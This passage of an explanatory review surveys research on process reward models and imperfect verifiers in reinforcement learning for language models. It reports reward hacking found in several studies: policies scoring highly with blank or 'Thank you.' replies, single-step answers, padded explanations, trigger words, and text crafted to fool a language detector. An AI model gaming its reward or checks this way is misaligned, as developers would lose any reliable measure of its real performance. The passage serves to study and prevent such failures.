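The usual rule gives the first line a high reward even though the solution fails, and it would give a string of safe remarks an even higher one. Cheng and colleagues' policy learned to write plans without carrying them out. PURE instead discourages everything that led to the error, including the sound first line, much as an outcome reward would if the final answer were wrong.

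With the usual rule, training collapsed at step 25. With PURE, it stayed stable for over 200 steps. Cheng and colleagues give these average accuracies on five sets of competition problems, using the best version of the policy saved during each run:

| Starting model | Answer check only | PRM only | PRM, with answer checks on 10% of problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
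| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

The reported average is 49.3%, but the five scores average 48.3%, so one of the published figures must be wrong. Either way, the PRM alone did about as well as answer checks alone and needed only about 30% of the training steps. The LISP tutor's results similarly suggested that feedback on steps mainly makes learning faster.

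The 53.3% is less impressive than it looks, because most of the gain came from AMC23, a set of only 40 problems. Without AMC23, the mixed reward averaged 46.0% and answer checks averaged 45.3%. But the mixed reward was also best for the other two starting models, whose gains didn't depend on AMC23.

PURE delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. In every run that used the PRM alone, the reward eventually rose while accuracy dropped, which happened at about step 270 in the main run. The policy had learned to reply "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or to write nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues explain that the PRM processes text from left to right, so its score for such a reply cannot take into account that nothing follows. The left-to-right scoring that keeps padding from raising the minimum therefore also prevents the PRM from detecting that the solution is missing.

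In their experiments, checking answers on 10% of the problems was enough to stop this. But when they doubled the weight of the PRM's rewards, training collapsed at step 365. The policy had begun to write long, repetitive solutions that still contained the right answer, and neither the answer check nor the PRM penalized them. The collapse came about five updates after the first signs of this.

### The same method with other reward models

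*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* reports a less encouraging rerun of PURE. One of the PRMs in the rerun learned from the human labels of PRM800K, as Cheng and colleagues' had. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on this PRM's scores, it collapsed in fewer than 50 steps and wrote blank or nearly blank replies, which the PRM scored at about 0.65. Adding answer checks on 10% of the problems didn't prevent the collapse. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B collapsed earlier in one run with answer checks than it did without them.

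The results may differ because the two PRMs came from different language models. The original used a mathematical model with 7 billion parameters, while the rerun used a general one with 14 billion. In any case, checking a few answers isn't a reliable fix.

The rerun's other PRM, trained without human labels, resisted hacking much better. Both mathematical policies finished training on its scores with no sign of hacking. They averaged 54.3% and 47.3% over three test sets, compared with 52.6% and 43.2% for copies trained on answer checks. But a third policy, Qwen2.5-7B, learned to write one correct step and stop. When asked to find c in the equation of a parabola through two given points, it wrote only that it would start by using the points, and the PRM scored this response 0.98.

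To see what made the difference, the researchers trained another PRM by the ordinary method, using labels from the unsupervised PRM. The policy trained on its scores no longer wrote blank replies but instead put a full solution into a single long step. The trick a policy finds therefore seems to depend more on the labels than on the training method.

A policy can put its whole solution into a single step by leaving out the blank lines between steps. The solution may well be correct, but the PRM then gives it only one score, so the policy no longer gets feedback on individual steps. A student can't do this with a tutor because the tutor's interface fixes the size of a step.

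### Adding answer checks safely

If the process reward keeps a fixed weight, a policy may eventually increase that reward at the expense of the outcome. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes this in a video-editing agent whose process reward kept rising after update 30 while its outcome reward fell. The agent kept calling tools to gather evidence but often stopped before committing to a final result. Lowering the weight of the process reward to zero between updates 20 and 30 reduced the problem, and the agent still reasoned at length and reflected often. However, a developer would have to find the right time to lower the weight for each task.

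Tan and colleagues' method, which uses the ratings only to rank right answers against each other, can keep the process reward throughout. Suppose a policy makes four attempts at a problem. The method turns the answer checks and the ratings into separate credits by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, then adds the two:

| Attempt | Answer | Rating | Credit from answer | Credit from rating | Total |
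|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 1 | 0.58 | 1.41 | 1.99 |
| B | right | 0.5 | 0.58 | −0.71 | −0.13 |
| C | right | 0.5 | 0.58 | −0.71 | −0.13 |
| D | wrong | not used | −1.73 | 0 | −1.73 |

Attempt D can't gain anything from a high judge score, so training can't collapse the way it did earlier. Across five starting models and six test sets, this method beat answer checks alone in 28 of 30 comparisons.

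In the example, training also makes attempts B and C slightly less likely, even though they reach the right answer, because the judge preferred A. If B used a valid method that the judge didn't recognize, training would still discourage it. The judge is also given a reference solution, which could bias it towards attempts that resemble the reference, as a stored query did in SQL-Tutor.

*Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the PRM out of the reward, which depends only on whether the answer is right. The policy generates more solutions than it needs for training, and the PRM helps decide which to keep. Among solutions with right answers, the method keeps those with the highest average step scores. It ranks solutions lower if they have only one step or too many, which should guard against the single-step trick.

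Before testing the method, Ye and colleagues had the language model Claude judge a sample of solutions, and it found flawed reasoning behind 26% of the right answers. Their filter removed 66% of these flawed solutions, but it discarded half of all the right answers, so random choice would have removed about 50% of them. About 18% of the solutions it kept were flawed. With equal computation, the method still beat competing methods by almost two points. The policy learns from the solutions the PRM prefers, so some pressure to exploit the PRM remains, but a wrong answer can't benefit from it.

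### Retraining the scorer

A PRM is most reliable on solutions like those it was trained on, but the policy's solutions become less like them as the policy trains. One remedy is to keep updating the PRM on the policy's latest solutions. Cui and colleagues compared a fixed PRM with updated ones. The fixed PRM was better at first at telling right solutions from wrong ones but got worse as training went on, while the updated PRMs improved. This supports the prediction based on students gaming tutors, although they did not compare these results with a policy trained only on final answers.

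An updated PRM also did better when it started as a copy of the policy than when it had first trained on 500,000 solutions from other models. Cui and colleagues suspect that those solutions were too different from the policy's own. If so, more training data cannot replace examples of what the policy currently writes.

A developer can also try to anticipate how a policy might exploit a PRM. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) trained one language model to turn correct steps into errors that a PRM would miss, while the PRM learned to catch them. Solutions guided by the resulting PRM were 3.4 points more accurate on average than those guided by the best alternative PRM, and 5.3 points more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of problems. But these gains came from using the PRM to choose among steps as a language model wrote them. A policy trained against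 the PRM might find exploits that involve no false step, such as stopping after the first line.

Updating can also fail in a way that is hard to detect. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a policy and its scorer may settle into a new, hidden form of reward hacking if they only adapt to each other. Cui and colleagues' PRM has some protection against this because it is updated using real checks of final answers. But those checks don't test whether the steps are sound, so a policy that often reaches right answers by faulty reasoning could train its PRM to score that reasoning highly. Cui and colleagues measured the PRM's accuracy by final answers, which wouldn't reveal this problem.

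## A rule-based step scorer with known defects

When a policy exploits a learned PRM, it can be hard to tell which flaw was responsible. A rule-based scorer can start out perfect, so researchers can introduce one flaw at a time and measure its effect on training. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) trained small language models on seven kinds of flawed scorer, including one that lacked a rule and one that used categories that were too coarse. This seems to be the closest anyone has come to training a policy on a tutor with gaps in its rules.

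### Scoring the reasons for a decision

The scorer scores explanations of access decisions. A set of rules determines whether an AI agent may take an action, such as sending an email. Each situation has ten details, including the tool, the user's role, whether the user has logged in and what the message contains. These combine into 124,416 situations, few enough for a program to work out the decision in every one. A language model receives the situation, the rules and the decision, and writes two to four sentences explaining it.

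Suppose the only rule blocks an email if the sender isn't logged in and the email contains passwords. An intern who isn't logged in tries to email passwords to a public website. Not being logged in and including passwords are together enough to block the email, whatever the other eight details are, but neither is enough alone. Arunkumar and colleagues call such a set of details a minimal sufficient reason. The program finds every such set by fixing some of the details and checking whether all the matching situations have the same decision.

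The exact score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, with deductions for stating the wrong decision or writing too much. Precision is the share of cited details that belong to some minimal sufficient reason. Recall is the share of one such reason that the explanation covers, using the reason it covers most fully. One explanation from the experiment cited eight details, three of which belonged to a minimal sufficient reason. Its recall was 1 and its precision was 3/8, so it scored 2 × 0.375 × 1 / 1.375, or about 0.55.

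The scorer gives each explanation a single score, so it is coarser than a PRM, which scores line by line. But it checks every cited detail and can distinguish a good reason from a bad one when both accompany the right decision.

### Selection error

Before training, the group measured how badly each flawed scorer ranked explanations. Selection error is the probability that, of two texts with different true scores, the scorer gives the worse one the higher score. A tie counts as half an error. For the intern's email, four explanations might score as follows:

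| Details cited | Exact score | Sufficiency score | Decision only | Exact score minus 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both relevant details | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Only the passwords | 0.67 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.37 |
| Both, plus six irrelevant ones | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Two irrelevant ones | 0.00 | 0.25 | 1 | −0.30 |
| **Selection error** | **0** | **0.25** | **0.50** | **0** |

The sufficiency score is the share of situations matching the cited details in which the decision is the same. It doesn't penalize padding, because an extra detail can't make the cited set less sufficient. It ties the first explanation with the third and ranks the third above the second, so its error across the six possible pairs is 1.5/6. The last scorer is always too strict, but it ranks every pair correctly.

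The group's own test used 60 situations and six kinds of prepared text, including padded text. The sufficiency score had a selection error of 0.208, while a score based only on the decision had an error of 0.504, which is no better than chance.

### Training on the flawed scorers

The policy was Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. At each of 150 training steps, it wrote eight explanations of one decision, and training favored those that scored above the average of the eight. Every run started from the same model, which had already been trained on sample explanations and had an exact score of 0.731.

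| Scorer used in training | Selection error | Average bias | Final exact score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| One rule deleted | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Coarse categories | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Language model picks out the cited details | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |
| Noise, 5% of details misread | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.821 |
| Noise, 15% misread | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
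| Noise, 30% misread | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 |
| Decision only | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| Recall only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |

Two figures in the last column are from two runs. A positive bias means the scorer's scores were too high. These selection errors come from the rule sets used in training, so they differ slightly from those of the first test. The final scores cover 96 decisions under four rule sets that the policy hadn't seen.

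The two runs with the exact scorer ended 0.067 apart, so small differences in the table mean little. Deleting a rule did no visible harm. The coarse scorer treated related details, such as three flags about a message's contents, as interchangeable, so an explanation could earn credit for citing the wrong one. Its average result was 0.047 below the exact scorer's, and its second run lost slightly more than 0.05, the limit the group had set for "harmless".

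The policy learned to pad its explanations with extra details when trained with the sufficiency score. The number of details per explanation rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other, but fell to just under four with the exact scorer. On the final test, the first run's explanations averaged 0.940 on the sufficiency score and 0.667 on the exact score. The explanations also used fewer words, so a length limit wouldn't have caught the padding. Scoring recall alone led to the same behavior, and a precision term would have discouraged it in both cases.

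The decision-only scorer failed for another reason. Nearly every explanation stated the right decision, so in 137 of the 150 steps all eight explanations in a group got the same score and there was nothing to learn from.

### Why a missing rule did little harm

A scorer that gets some decisions wrong can still be useful in training, because training compares explanations of the same decision. Deleting one particular rule changed the decision in 10.1% of all situations. If the scorer lacks the rule that blocks the intern's email, its remaining rules allow the email, and every explanation that correctly says "blocked" loses the same amount for a decision the scorer counts as wrong. Subtracting the group's average removes that loss, as it would for the scorer in the example that is always 0.3 too low. By the end of training, the scorers with a deleted rule were rating explanations more than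 0.3 too low on average, and the policy still learned to write good ones.

The 10.1% also comes from a different test, in which the group separately deleted each of eight rules from one fixed rule set. One deletion changed 10.1% of decisions, and the other seven changed between 2.3% and 6.1%. For training, the group deleted a rule from each of the sampled rule sets, but it doesn't report how many decisions that changed.

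This experiment hardly tests what happens when a tutor's missing rule penalizes only an unusual method. Suppose a policy writes eight solutions to 2(x + 3) = 10, and seven expand the brackets while one divides by 2 first. A scorer without the division rule marks down only the eighth. Because the other seven keep their scores, the loss no longer cancels, and training makes division less likely. The closest case among the access rules occurs when either of two rules would justify a decision, and deleting one lowers the score of explanations that cite it. The selection error of 0.066 suggests that such reversals were uncommon. The result is therefore reassuring about scorers that are too harsh on everything, but much less so about those that reject unusual methods.

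### Generous and strict scorers

Arunkumar and colleagues estimate the damage, meaning the loss compared with the exact scorer's average result, as:

```
damage ≈ k × s × u
```

Here, s is the selection error and u is the share of training steps in which the scores within a group differed. The best-fitting k was 1.81 for generous scorers and 0.77 for strict ones. For the first sufficiency run, the formula gives 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547, or 0.207, and the actual damage was 0.204. For the decision-only run, it gives about 0.07, less than half the actual 0.158.

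Their explanation for the difference is sensible. A generous scorer can reward something the policy can do every time, such as citing nearly everything, so training steadily reinforces it. A strict scorer that misjudges good work mostly wastes training.

But the result depends heavily on u. Refitting the same 13 runs without u reverses the order, giving 0.60 for generous scorers and 0.76 for strict ones. The table shows why. Recall-only scoring and 15% noise had nearly the same selection error, and the policies trained with noise ended slightly lower. But the recall-only scorer harmed the policies in half as many updates, because all eight explanations tied in the other half.

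The comparison also confounds strictness with randomness, because all the strict scorers with a selection error above 0.1 had random noise, which no policy can learn to exploit or avoid. Nobody trained a policy on a scorer that consistently rejected one good kind of explanation, as a tutor missing a correct rule would.

### Repeating the experiment

The group rewrote the training program and repeated the experiment in eight configurations, using Qwen3-4B and another small model, Phi-3.5-mini. The sufficiency score did damage in all ten runs, and in seven of them the damage was more than twice its standard error. It always did more damage than deleting a rule. In the setup closest to the original, deleting a rule and using coarse categories again did almost no damage.

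The case against generous scorers is stronger here. The sufficiency score lowered performance by 0.083 and 0.093 in its two runs, while 15% noise lowered it by only 0.018 and 0.012 in its two. Recall-only scoring lowered it by 0.122. This comparison can be made without u because the selection errors were nearly equal.

The sufficiency score did less damage in the new runs, where it lowered results by between 0.017 and 0.096, than in the original experiment, where it lowered them by 0.218 on average. The group tested several technical explanations, including the numerical precision of the model's weights, and none accounted for the gap. More preliminary training did increase the damage for Phi, from 0.017 to 0.087, while raising its result with the exact scorer from 0.672 to 0.764, so a policy may need some skill before it can exploit a scorer.

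The domain is also narrow. In a test on 14 real access policies, the minimal reasons had only one or two details, and the untrained model already scored 0.759. Little training took place, and no scorer did measurable damage. In a separate test on five of these policies, the model that had learned to pad cited nearly every detail and still got the highest average exact score, 0.779, though not by a significant margin. When a situation has only a few details, padding lowers precision only slightly, so even an exact score can fail to reveal it.

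### Mistakes that a policy can learn to trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a program that checks answers to arithmetic problems. One version accepted any solution containing the word "Certainly", and another accepted any containing "python". *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that final accuracy was 85.6% with a perfect checker, 64.3% with the "Certainly" error and 0.6% with the "python" error.

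The difference arose because the models still mostly reasoned correctly after "Certainly", but after "python" they wrote code that they couldn't run and then made up a result. Egashira and colleagues measure this with conditional advantage, the average credit that a perfect checker would give to the attempts containing the word. If two of four attempts are right, each right attempt gets +1 and each wrong one gets −1. A word that appears only in the wrong attempts therefore has a conditional advantage of −1, and rewarding it trains the policy to produce wrong attempts. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear before they did any harm.

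They conclude that a checker's initial error rate doesn't predict the damage. Arunkumar and colleagues present selection error as a measure that does, but two problems remain. In another of Egashira and colleagues' tests, the checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one. Accepting them on only one side of the right answer did more harm than accepting them on both, even though the one-sided checker made fewer errors. Its selection error would also have been lower, so that measure would have wrongly ranked it as the less harmful checker.

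The other problem is that selection error depends on the sample texts. Arunkumar and colleagues included padded explanations, and padding was the trick their policy found. If none of the samples had mentioned "python", the faulty checker's selection error would have been 0. Whoever writes the samples has to foresee the policy's tricks, much as a tutor's developers have to foresee students' solutions. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that what developers observe during training is generally not enough to detect wrongly accepted answers, and propose independently checking whether some of the policy's work is correct.

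Some consistent errors are harmless. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines code tests that accept the same wrong program every time. Gupta and Joshi report that these errors raised the training reward by 8.37 points but left accuracy on held-out tests practically unchanged. This is probably because a wrong program that passes one weak test doesn't help with the next problem, whereas padding works on every problem.

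Wrongly rejecting good answers usually only delayed learning. In an extreme case, Egashira and colleagues' checker rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to reply in Chinese, and its accuracy recovered. The other model, OLMo, filled its replies with repeated English words that confused the language detector. Real mathematics checkers mostly make milder errors. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) finds that a trailing period or a line break is often enough to get a correct answer rejected. A policy can avoid such errors by changing its format, but if a PRM consistently rejects a valid method, the policy can avoid that error just as easily by giving up the method. Accuracy might barely drop on problems that other methods can solve, so a developer who tracked only accuracy could miss the loss.

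### Random mistakes

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) are more optimistic about faulty scorers than other researchers. They trained Qwen3 8B to write short programs and randomly reversed the test results. Reversing them for 20% of groups lowered the model's score by less than one point on average, and reversing them for 30% lowered it by about two. Given the uncertainty, the loss at 20% could be nearly three points.

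In these runs, a reversal affected every attempt in a group. If A is the credit that an attempt should get, a reversed group gives −A, so at an error rate of p the average credit is:

```
(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A
```

At a 20% error rate, learning still moves in the right direction at 60% of its normal strength. Errors in single attempts instead change the ranking within a group and appear to do more harm. Reversing 10% of individual attempts lowered Qwen's best result from 0.900 to 0.864, while errors affecting whole groups lowered it to 0.891.

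Arunkumar and colleagues' 15% noise did much more damage, but the percentages measure different things. Theirs is the chance of misreading each of ten details, so 80% of explanations have at least one detail misread. Their result also depended on the training method. Under an earlier setup that didn't limit the size of updates, the same noise lowered the score to 0.083, and even one run with the exact scorer fell to 0.401.

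Plesner and colleagues redrew the errors each time a problem came up, and they don't claim that training tolerates persistent bias. When they used language models as judges, the best result was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. With the smaller judge, the policy's real performance peaked early and then declined while the judge's scores kept rising. They ran each judge only once, but the pattern resembles a policy exploiting a learned PRM.

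In *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) appear to contradict the finding about generous scorers. They added random errors to the answer checks for GSM8K's grade-school problems and concluded that wrongly rejecting answers hurts more than wrongly accepting them. Their formulas don't support this well. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the fitted formula predicts that a 30% rate of either error alone would raise final accuracy by about 8 points. For the 0.5-billion-parameter model, it predicts a loss of about 6 points from wrong acceptances and 2 from wrong rejections, which is the reverse of their conclusion. They ran each setting only once, so even the apparent benefits may be due to chance.

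Gupta and Joshi also describe a code-generation study by Rad and colleagues in which wrong acceptances did slightly more harm than wrong rejections at the same total error rate. When errors are random, the evidence doesn't clearly favor generous or strict scorers. Wrong acceptances are more dangerous when a policy can learn to trigger them.

### Symbolic solvers as step scorers

*Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains language models with something close to model tracing, using programs that can solve a puzzle from any position. A move earns +1 if the solver would choose it or rates it equally good, 0 if it is any other legal move, and usually −1 if it breaks the rules.

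They tried this on Sudoku, Minesweeper and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. The table gives the share of puzzles that Qwen3-4B solved:

| | Sokoban | Sudoku | Minesweeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Outcome reward | 12.2% | 29.0% | 4.2% |
| Solver's step rewards | 28.4% | 80.6% | 32.6% |

These are large gains, but the rewards weren't the only difference. With step rewards, the policy proposed four moves at each position and the program played one of the highest-scoring ones, so training also visited better positions. Yuan and colleagues didn't match total computation either.

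The solver scores moves more strictly than the puzzles require. In Sokoban, only the first moves of a shortest solution earn +1. A harmless detour earns 0, the same as pushing a box into a corner where it is permanently stuck. As with the LISP tutor, this strictness needn't hurt the learner as long as the required path is good.

In this setup, success in Sokoban fell from 28.4% to 14.6% when Yuan and colleagues swapped the +1 and 0 scores for a random 20% of legal moves. Success was slightly higher, at 16.8%, when they swapped 40%, which suggests that results vary a good deal between training runs. The loss at 20% is much larger than Plesner and colleagues found, but these errors changed the ranking of moves within a group and also affected which move the program played next.

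Most real tasks have no such solver. For customer-service tasks, Yuan and colleagues used a stronger language model's actions as the reference, although that model can't list every acceptable action. On new airline tasks, a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters trained this way succeeded 46.4% of the time, compared with 34.8% after training on outcomes. On new retail tasks, the figures were 55.3% and 43.4%. So an incomplete reference can still improve a policy a lot. In telecom, which wasn't part of the training, the model succeeded 22.5% of the time, only slightly more than the untrained model's 20.2%, and it solved 5 of 114 tasks in all three attempts, compared with 8 for the untrained model.
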